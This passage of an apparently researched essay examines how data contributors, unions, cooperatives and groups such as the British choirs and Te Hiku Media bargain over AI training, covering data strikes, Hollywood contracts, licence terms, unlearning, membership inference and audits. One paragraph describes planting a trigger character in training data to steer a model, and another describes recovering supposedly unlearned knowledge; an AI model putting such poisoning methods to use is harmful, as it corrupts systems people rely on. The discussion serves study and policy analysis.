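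A data cooperative belongs to its members, who normally have one vote each. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, defines them as organisations that help members exercise their rights, discuss the purposes and conditions of data use, and negotiate terms before members consent. A group seeking influence over AI training would need to do almost exactly these things.

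The act also regulates other intermediaries between people and the companies that want their data. They must notify a public authority and may not use the data for their own purposes. An intermediary that serves individuals must act in their best interests. These rules should prevent a conflict of interest like the one that arose when Warner bought STIM's attribution provider.

However, the act does not require any developer to deal with an intermediary. It also states that data protection rights are personal and that people cannot waive them. Unlike a songwriter who has given a society an exclusive mandate, a cooperative's member can still make her own deal with a developer at any time. This protects her from a bad cooperative but makes it harder for members to maintain a joint refusal.

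In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the act and moving a lighter version of its rules into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and intermediaries would no longer have to be legally separate from a company's other services. These changes could help small cooperatives by lowering their costs, but they would also make it easier for a company with its own interest in the data to run an intermediary. They would not give members any more power over developers.

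### What became of real examples

MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store copies of their medical data and decide which research projects may use it. Account holders can join the cooperative and vote. MIDATA does not pay for data because its founders did not want money to influence patients' decisions. Most AI licences do the reverse, offering contributors payment without a say. However, the decisions MIDATA's contributors make concern research projects, not commercial language models.

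In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed an "Urban Data Trust" to approve data collection in a new district. Critics objected that the company had designed the body meant to supervise it. Sidewalk Labs dropped the trust in 2019 and abandoned the district project in 2020. Smaller trusts, such as one for recordings that British choirs made to train AI, have been easier to set up.

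In 2024 the startup Vana launched a group for Reddit users, whose members used their legal right to download their Reddit data, pooled it and voted on its use. Users give Reddit a non-exclusive licence, so they were free to license their posts to others as well. About 140,000 people contributed data. Reddit accused Vana of exploiting its export system and banned the group's forum. The group was larger than GEMA, but it had only about one user for every 900 who visit Reddit daily. It has no publicly known sale close in size to Google's contract.

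Drivers have had more success obtaining their data than selling it. The British organisation Worker Info Exchange helped Uber and Ola drivers demand the data behind automated decisions about their work, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court largely ruled in the drivers' favour. Working through the organisation let drivers share the cost of a lawsuit and the expertise to win it, while each kept her own rights. Contributors to AI models could use the same method to learn what a developer holds about them, but a right to see data does not include a right to set conditions on its use.

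### Data strikes

In a data strike, many people stop supplying data or delete what they have supplied, to make a company's software worse until the company changes its behaviour. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against film recommendation systems. They found that a large enough strike could noticeably damage the systems, particularly if users both stopped supplying new data and had their old data deleted.

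It is harder to weaken a language model by withholding data. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compared models of 1.5 billion weights trained with and without data from websites that had blocked AI crawlers. As of January 2025, leaving out those sites made almost no difference to general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers made models worse at biomedical questions. The models were small by current standards, and the website owners had not coordinated their blocking. Still, the results suggest that a strike by specialists would have more effect than a much larger strike by people who write on general topics.

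Deleting old work is also difficult. After Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, made a deal with OpenAI in 2024, some users tried to remove or deface their answers. The site restored the answers and suspended users. Its terms allowed this because users had granted it a permanent licence to their answers.

Changing data can have more effect than withholding it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues studied software that identified job seekers' skills from their résumés. If a small fraction of people inserted the same unusual character throughout their résumés, they could train the software to associate it with a skill they chose. A group too small for an effective data strike might therefore still influence a model. But corrupting training data could break a platform's terms or the law, and it could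 harm people who rely on the model.

In 2021, patients in England used opt-outs to delay a government plan to collect their records from family doctors for planning and research. More than a million people opted out in June alone, and the government postponed the plan and promised stronger safeguards. Opting out was free and took a few minutes. A minister could lose votes over the plan, whereas an AI company has less to fear from people who are not its customers.

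Vincent, a computer scientist, argues that people should bargain over data in groups and work out what it is worth before negotiating. His proposal includes standard contracts and builds on the 2025 paper on collective bargaining in the information economy. He also thinks many AI developers would benefit from clearer rules, because they sell text and images that competitors can also copy.

In his example, an AI company risks losing $5 billion in contracts to a rival that has trained a cheaper model on its outputs. Stricter rules would stop the rival but make the company pay $3 billion for other people's data, leaving it $2 billion better off. Some developers might accept such rules for this reason, but they wouldn't necessarily support them, because, as Vincent admits, each would prefer an exemption that lets it keep using other people's data for free.

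He also acknowledges a conflict with people who want knowledge to be free. If programmers refuse to license their answers while Wikipedia's editors and other volunteers publish similar information openly, the programmers have less bargaining power. He would let communities keep publishing openly if they choose to, which seems right, but it means a data strike can fail even if all its members keep to it.

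### What screenwriters won without owning their scripts

American film and television studios usually hold the copyright in the scripts that writers produce for them, as Henerson (2026) notes in the Writers Guild of America's magazine. Yet in 2023 the guild won some of the first enforceable limits on AI at work after a 148-day strike, according to Rutgers SMLR, a university school of labour relations.

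The 2023 contract does not let studios treat AI text as a writer's work. Suppose a studio has an AI system generate a screenplay and hires a writer to improve it. Under the contract, she counts as the first writer, so the studio can't pay her the lower fee for a rewrite or give her less credit. The studio also can't force her to use AI, and it must tell her if material it gives her came from AI, as WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

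These rules limit how employers use AI, but not how developers train it. The guild could only reserve the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids such training (WGA, 2023).

The unions negotiated again three years later. Writers approved a new contract on 24 April and actors followed in June, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). Directors also approved a four-year contract in June, according to *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (Ray, 2026). The table includes an earlier agreement for actors in advertisements.

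| Agreement | Training AI on members' work | Other limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | Guild may argue that it is forbidden | AI text does not reduce a writer's fee or credit; no duty to use AI |
| Actors in advertisements, 2025 | Requires the union's consent | Payments to benefit funds when an advertisement uses a synthetic performer |
| Writers, 2026 | Notice of some licences, and a meeting on request | Keeps the 2023 limits |
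| Actors in film and television, 2026 | Notice of some licences, and a meeting on request | Limits on synthetic performers; no use of digital replicas to get round a strike |

The writers' new clause is narrow. Under the agreement text published by the WGA, a studio must notify the guild if an outside company pays the studio for a licence to train a commercial, publicly available generative AI system. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet it to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The guild cannot block the licence or demand a share of the money. The clause does not apply when a studio trains its own system or licenses a sister company. In those cases, the guild still has its general right under labour law to ask for relevant information.

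In 2026 the writers' health fund was running short, and their guild accepted a fourth contract year in return for higher contributions to the fund, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. The companies agreed to put in $280 million of new money. Members may well have preferred health insurance to a veto over AI training. A society for data contributors would face the same kind of choice whenever a developer offered more money for fewer conditions.

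### What actors won

The 2026 film and television contract also restricts "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like human performers but do not copy a particular person. Producers say they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", and they must notify the union and bargain first. If they break these promises, the union can take them to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human actor would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

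Another clause protects the union's power to strike. A producer may not use an actor's digital replica during a strike if the use requires her consent and she could have refused to do the work herself. Otherwise a studio could scan its actors and keep filming without them. Data contributors have no similar protection when a developer replaces them with a model trained on their earlier work.

The strongest term on training is in the advertising contract, which actors won without a strike, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In its summary of the contract, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2025) says a producer may not train generative AI on work done under the contract, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. This gives actors a collective veto even though they do not own the advertisements. The veto binds only the companies that sign the contract, so it does not bind a developer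 that copies the finished advertisement from the internet.

SAG-AFTRA did not win a right to consent to AI training from film studios in 2023. In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, the union told members that none of the Hollywood unions had won that right. It described members' control over digital replicas as a negotiated exception to the employer's ownership.

Dalton reported that only about 19% of eligible members voted on the 2026 film and television contract, and more than 90% of those who voted approved it. Still, the union put the whole agreement to its members, which STIM and GEMA are not known to have done with their AI licences.

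### Where the bargaining power comes from

A studio owns last year's scripts but needs new ones for next year, so if its writers strike, it soon has nothing to film. It also cannot sue them for price-fixing, because they are employees in a union. The writers' bargaining power depends both on being hard to replace and on this legal protection. Reddit needed the work that its forum moderators withdrew, but it could replace the moderators. The Washington lawyers were harder for the city to replace, but their joint refusal to work was held to violate competition law.

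Screenwriters lose their copyright because they are employees, but being employees also gives them the right to bargain as a union. American playwrights usually keep the copyright in their plays, so the law treats them as independent owners and they cannot bargain collectively as employees. A playwright can refuse to license her play for training, but she generally has to refuse alone. A collecting society for playwrights could restore some collective power.

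Unions can insist on bargaining over wages, hours and working conditions but not over other subjects, and AI falls partly outside these three, as SAG-AFTRA told its members. An actor's digital replica clearly affects her work, but a ban on using a model for surveillance probably would not count as a working condition, in which case a union could ask for the ban but could not lawfully strike to get it.

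The unions also have contracts with studios, not with the developers of most large models. The writers' guild (WGA) has publicly urged studio heads to act against AI companies, because the studios own the scripts and can sue. The WGA says it joined other unions in October 2026 in a brief supporting the *New York Times* against OpenAI and Microsoft. A strike might make a studio enforce its copyright, but writers have so far had to rely on persuasion.

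Timing is another weakness. RedShark News points out that actors cannot strike over AI until 2030 because their contract runs for four years. AI could change a lot in that time. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union, has called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He was promoting his own members' negotiations, but the 2023 limits did take effect while American courts and legislators were only beginning to consider the subject.

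Among contributors without copyright, data labellers are most like screenwriters. Developers need fresh labels for new models, and skilled labellers, such as doctors who grade medical answers, are hard to replace. If the law treated labellers as employees of the developer as well as of its contractor, they could bargain with the developer over how their labels train a model and perhaps refuse some projects. Developers can weaken their bargaining position by moving the work to another country or having AI label the data.

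Chatbot users also supply new data every day, and many of them pay for the service. Unlike a novelist whose books a developer copied years ago, they can threaten to switch to a competitor or turn off training in their settings. But few users know each other, and each loses a useful tool by leaving. An organisation acting for them would have to make switching easy and tell many users at once when to switch.

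## Conditions on how models are trained and deployed

A developer keeps making decisions about a model for years after it first copies anyone's work. It chooses what else to train on, whether to publish the weights, which customers to accept and when to build a successor. Contributors could try to influence these decisions through a licence clause, a vote, a right to inspect records or a seat on the developer's board. Two examples in the table, 15 British choirs and the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, come from outside the collecting societies.

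| Decision | What could reach it | Who has obtained something close | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data enter | Opt-in clause; audit of training files | British publishers, who choose works under the Copyright Licensing Agency's scheme; actors in advertisements | Training records; a whistleblower; copied passages in outputs |
| Purpose of training | Purpose clause; members' vote on it | The choirs (non-commercial only) | New products; customer contracts |
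| Release of weights | Clause on release; approval by vote; board seat | Kopinor and the choirs, on the licence for released models | Anyone can see a public release |
| Permitted uses | List of banned uses; agreement with each user | Te Hiku Media, for its own tools | Usage logs if the developer hosts the model; otherwise mostly by chance |
| Retraining | New licence for each version | STIM | Release dates; training records |
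| Labelling | Licence clause; legislation | STIM | Checks on published outputs |
| Withdrawal | Duty to delete data and retire the model | The choirs, for data but not models | Inspection of storage; tests on the model |

Nearly all of these gains are licence clauses. A members' vote binds the society, but it binds the developer only if the licence requires the members' approval for a decision such as releasing the weights. No society is known to have won such a clause.

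A board seat could give contributors a say in decisions that nobody foresaw when writing the licence. But company directors generally owe their duties to the company, so a director chosen by contributors could not simply vote as the contributors wished. No contributor body is publicly known to hold a board seat at a large AI developer. An advisory committee is easier to get. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a Google project in which an Indigenous committee advises on how to govern the recordings, which Google does not own.

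Releasing a model's weights is the easiest decision to observe and the hardest to reverse. Anyone can copy published weights, fine-tune away the safeguards and run the model where no auditor will see it. Some licences try to deal with this by banning uses such as military work and requiring each user to pass the ban on to later users. In her talk *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, Chandrasekhar warns that individual creators struggle to track violations. She also describes a licence from the Allen Institute for AI that required users to report new uses and provided for a public list of violators. The institute applied it to a large text dataset, but switched to a more permissive licence after the community objected.

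### Fifteen choirs and one dataset

A British art project consulted its contributors about conditions more thoroughly than STIM or GEMA is known to have done. In 2024 the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 community choirs singing songs that the artists had written for training AI models. Researchers at IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers at Stability AI worked with them on the models for *The Call*, an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. The Art Newspaper (2024) reported that the project would also test a recommendation that cultural organisations experiment with data trusts.

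*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the project's organisers, reports the singers' views. An independent data steward held online meetings to explain how training works, then surveyed the singers. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their singing, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. Over 92% wanted credit for their choir, while 34% wanted it for themselves. Some found it dehumanising to have their performances called "data". The paper reports more than 100 responses from each choir, which is hard to reconcile with its description of hundreds of singers in all, so the total was probably just over 100.

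The singers then used Polis, an online tool in which people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. The software groups people who vote alike. The exercise started with 20 statements, and 37 singers cast just over 700 votes, or about 19 each. They fell into three groups. One was fairly relaxed about sharing the recordings, while the other two opposed public sharing and commercial use.

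All three groups agreed on some points. About 90% of voters would share the dataset with users who complied with its licence, and around 80% supported non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and passed on the same terms. Ding and colleagues concluded that a standard Creative Commons licence with those conditions would suit the group. But only 37 people voted, so 90% is about 33 people, and singers who take part in online polls may have different views from those who don't.

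The organisers also created a "trusted data intermediary", a team of curators, lawyers and the data steward, with a company to sign and enforce contracts. It has two sources of authority:

- Singers have performers' rights in recordings of their singing. An agreement with the intermediary uses these rights to set terms on who may use the dataset, for what purpose, and with what credit, payment and security.
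- A soloist's voice can identify her, so data protection law applies. Soloists can sign a mandate that lets the intermediary exercise their data rights for them, for example by asking a company to delete a recording.

A collecting society's mandate normally covers only copyright or similar rights. Adding data rights gives the society another way to challenge a developer, which could help where a copyright exception allows training.

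The licence that Serpentine (2025) published in January was stricter than the one the poll had suggested. It can be revoked, lasts for an agreed period and forbids users to redistribute the recordings, whereas a Creative Commons licence cannot be revoked and lets anyone pass the material on. Users may train models only for non-commercial art, research, education or private purposes, and may not extract the soloists' voices. If they publish a model, they must release it under the Creative Commons terms. Commercial users must ask permission, which Serpentine can refuse.

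Users who break the terms lose the licence automatically and must delete the dataset, including any larger dataset they have mixed it into. The deletion clause does not mention models they have already trained. Under its terms, the licence does not restrict anything the law allows without permission. British law allows copying for computational analysis in non-commercial research, so some researchers may not need the licence.

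Serpentine's *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* lists 483 recordings, of which only a compressed preview was available. It had 21 downloads in a month, and no commercial licensee is publicly known. The public could still add their voices at a final session before the exhibition closed, and again at a festival in June 2025, where singers had to sign a rights agreement, according to SXSW London's *Holly Herndon Ai Choral Dataset Recording*.

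The choirs influenced the conditions because Serpentine asked them before it released anything. But their votes were advisory. Serpentine also both commissioned the exhibition and runs the intermediary, and critics of Toronto's Urban Data Trust objected to a similar double role. There is no sign that Serpentine has misused its position, but singers who disagreed with it would have no elected board to turn to.

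### Te Hiku Media puts control before payment

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes, gained more control by building its own models. The station works to revive the tribes' language, te reo Māori. To train speech recognition software, it offered a $5,000 prize to the community group that recorded the most sentences. Within ten days, about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla and reached 86% accuracy.

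Te Hiku told contributors that they would still own their recordings and that it would act as *kaitiaki*, or guardian. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the principle of guardianship. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* explains that Te Hiku will not release Māori data openly, because most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology as companies do. Organisations that want the data must respect Māori values, stay within what contributors agreed to and return any benefits, including money, to Māori, so payment alone is not enough to get access.

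Outsiders can use Te Hiku's tools over the internet without receiving the recordings or the weights, but they must first sign a binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance, tracking or mining Māori data (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). No collecting society has published an AI licence with this kind of ban. Te Hiku did not have to negotiate the ban with a developer because it develops the tools itself, and it can cut off a user if it discovers a breach.

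This independence depends partly on public money. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reports that a government ministry funds the station's main AI programme, a seven-year project that should also help speakers of other small languages. A group without such support might have to take money from a developer and accept weaker terms.

Te Hiku also cannot control recordings that other people put online. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reported that OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 1,381 hours of te reo Māori from the web. That is more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its competition. In *Māori language governance & removal*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without the Māori recordings and releasing it again. Even if OpenAI had agreed,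 people who had already downloaded the old weights could have kept using them.

By April 2022, no organisation except Te Hiku had used its data licence, and it was unclear whether a court would enforce it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has neither a law on Māori data sovereignty nor collective privacy rights. At a summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig was still urging Māori to keep their data away from large technology companies (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

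Guardians can also have their own interests. The Māori commentator Taiuru praises Te Hiku's work but points out that it had a conflict of interest in speaking out against Lionbridge, a company that wanted to collect Māori speech. A contributor might reasonably prefer to take Lionbridge's money, and a guardian that also builds speech tools is not a neutral judge of that choice.

### Removing work from a finished model

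The developer of a model that has already been trained could try machine unlearning to meet a deadline like the ten working days in Spain's draft decree. Unlearning aims to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the work.

Retraining a model without a work removes that work's influence, but can cost as much as building the model did. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues reduced this cost by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal parts, removing one work means retraining at most a twentieth of the system. But each model learns from less data, which can make the system less accurate, and developers of large language models normally train one model on all the data.

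Other methods adjust a trained model's weights, for instance by training it further to make certain passages less likely. They cost far less but often hide material without removing it. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested models after such treatment and found that they kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each, a common way of making a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. In the same year, Deeb and Roger retrained treated models on some of the supposedly deleted facts. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on deleted facts left out of the retraining.

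Later methods resist some of these attacks, but short of retraining a large model, no accepted method can show that it has lost all influence of a work. How much this matters depends on why the contributor objects. A filter may be enough for a songwriter who wants a chatbot to stop printing her lyrics, but it doesn't help one who objects to her work having been used to build a surveillance system.

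Developers could also design models so that contributors can withdraw their data later. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI presented FlexOlmo, a language model with separate modules that data owners can train on their own collections. Owners never have to hand over their texts, and the developer can later switch off a module without retraining the rest of the model. A single novelist has too little text to train a useful module, but a society could train one for all its members and withdraw it if the developer broke the licence. Removing one member's books from the society's module would be harder than switching off the whole module.

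Where removal is impossible, a licence could require the developer to retire the model. American consumer law has a precedent in the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order that Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A court might hesitate to make a developer delete a model that millions of people use over one copied book. A licence could reserve retirement for serious breaches and set smaller penalties, such as a ban on new customers, for others.

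### Finding out what a developer used

None of these remedies helps a contributor who does not know that a developer used her work. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) likewise notes that stewards of shared datasets cannot easily monitor use unless developers disclose their training data.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that bring new general-purpose models to the European market to publish a summary of their training content. Companies with older models have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, companies must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of web domains by volume of text scraped. Small companies may list fewer domains. A company must say whether it has licensed data from rightsholders, but it does not have to name them. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover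 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

GEMA might learn from such a summary that a developer copied a lyrics website, but not which songs the developer kept. A poet with a small website would probably learn nothing. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports a concern that transparency rules mostly help large rightsholders, who can afford to act on what they discover. A collecting society could reduce that advantage by checking the summaries on behalf of all its members.

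Contributors can also test the model itself through membership inference, which compares how well the model predicts a particular text with how well it predicts similar texts, on the theory that it will do better on those it trained on. In 2024 Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on language models whose training data they knew, and in most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. Developers often use each text only once or a few times, so one text has little effect on the model. Texts outside the training data also share many phrases with texts in it, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

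False alarms are a further problem. If a society runs a test on 10,000 songs and the test wrongly flags 5% of unused works, the society will accuse the developer of using about 500 songs even if the developer used none. To measure this error rate, the society needs songs that the developer certainly did not use but that otherwise resemble the disputed ones, and such songs may not exist.

Tests of whether a model was trained on particular texts work better on large collections than on single texts. Maini and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from many texts and could tell whether a model had been trained on a given dataset. Their method requires comparable texts that were never public, such as unpublished drafts. A society with thousands of members could gather far more of these than one author.

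A contributor has strong evidence that a model was trained on her work if the model reproduces a long passage from it, as GEMA had with song lyrics. But a model may have been trained on her work without reproducing any of it. The legal presumption of use that the European Parliament has asked for would help in such cases.

A society with a licence can ask for the right to an audit. An independent auditor could compare the society's catalogue with the developer's training files without showing either side the other's full list. The auditor would need to see the original logs, because a developer could leave files out of a copy. The auditor would also need to look for altered copies of works, because a simple comparison misses those with even a few words changed.

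Auditing how customers use a model is harder, because the developer may have promised them confidentiality, and a contract with a military or intelligence agency may be secret by law. A collecting society concerned about military or intelligence uses could require the developer to certify every year that it has no such customers, and to pay a large penalty if the statement is false. Enforcing the penalty would still depend on somebody revealing the truth.

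### Renewal and new work

A collecting society that licenses each model separately can respond to a breach by refusing to license the next model, but a society that has sold permanent rights for a single payment can only sue.

Suppose a developer plans three more models, and access to a society's new work would add €800,000 to its profit on each, after the licence fee. The developer could also earn €2 million from a surveillance contract that the licence forbids. If the society were certain to find out and refuse to renew, the developer would lose €2.4 million and should turn the contract down. If the chance of discovery were only 50%, the expected loss would be €1.2 million and the contract would be profitable. In this example, the threat of non-renewal works only if the chance of discovery is at least 83%, unless the society can also claim damages. The society therefore needs audits as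 well as the power to refuse renewal.

Journalists can threaten to refuse access to their work more credibly than novelists whose books the developer has already copied. A society that represents both could refuse the developer access to news until the developer respected its conditions on the novels, if the journalists were willing to risk their income and competition law allowed it.

Negotiating again for every model would take a lot of time. Jurcys and Fenwick suggest that AI agents could negotiate access, credit and payment for individual creators, which might make frequent renewals practical. But they warn that such agents might collude or fail to coordinate. Coordination is essential for a surveillance ban, because a developer could otherwise make deals with the contributors whose agents asked for the least.

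### When contributors and the public disagree

Contributors may not want what is best for everyone else. A medical publisher might forbid a chatbot from answering patients' questions because the answers compete with its textbooks. A drug company might withhold studies that show side effects. Both would be acting within their rights as owners, but users would get worse answers.

Refusals can also distort a model because some kinds of source refuse more often than others. Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that website owners had fully restricted about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, but more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Developers who respect these restrictions lose a disproportionate share of the better material. The earlier experiment with sites that block AI crawlers suggests that this would reduce a model's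 medical knowledge more than its general knowledge.

A veto by contributors could make a model safer or less safe, depending on what they remove. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the subject, and its unrelated abilities did not suffer. But Li and colleagues (2025) found that adding some text from the abusive forum 4chan to a small model's training data made toxic output easier to suppress afterwards. Contributors would have no particular expertise in predicting how a removal would affect safety.

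One reply is that refusing to take part does not require a public mandate. A novelist who keeps her books out of a weapons project does not decide national defence policy, because the developer can use other books. This is convincing for one novelist, but less so for a society whose works the developer cannot replace. Its refusal may decide the matter for everyone, so the public has more reason to ask who gave it that power.

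Regulators have a better claim than contributor bodies to act for people who are affected by a model but contributed nothing to it. For example, a woman whom a surveillance system wrongly identifies may have contributed none of its training data. The European Commission also has powers under the AI Act that no contributor body can match. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if necessary, order the developer to withdraw the model from the market.

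Regulators can enforce only the rules that legislators have passed. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A licence condition could cover those uses, at least where the developer needs the licence. Contributors could also act while legislators are still debating, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023.

Another way to involve the public is to ask a cross-section of people how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, using the same Polis software as the choirs. Anthropic trained a small model on the results. This model showed less bias than a comparison model across nine social categories and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle based on the exercise,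 about disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models, but the participants could not require it to adopt the others.

Such a panel represents the public much better than a society of professional authors does, but the developer can ignore it, whereas a society with valuable rights may be able to enforce what it asks for. A society could let a randomly chosen panel of users and other members of the public help write its conditions on deployment. The society's members would still decide alone whether a model may imitate them or train on their work. They might object to sharing power over a licence that only they can grant, but their conditions would be easier to defend if a developer or a government accused them of serving only their own interests.

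Te Hiku avoids much of this conflict because the people who recorded te reo Māori largely belong to the community that uses its tools. If Te Hiku set conditions that made the tools worse, its own contributors would notice. A society that licenses novels to a general-purpose chatbot has no such check, since most of the chatbot's users aren't novelists and have no vote in the society.
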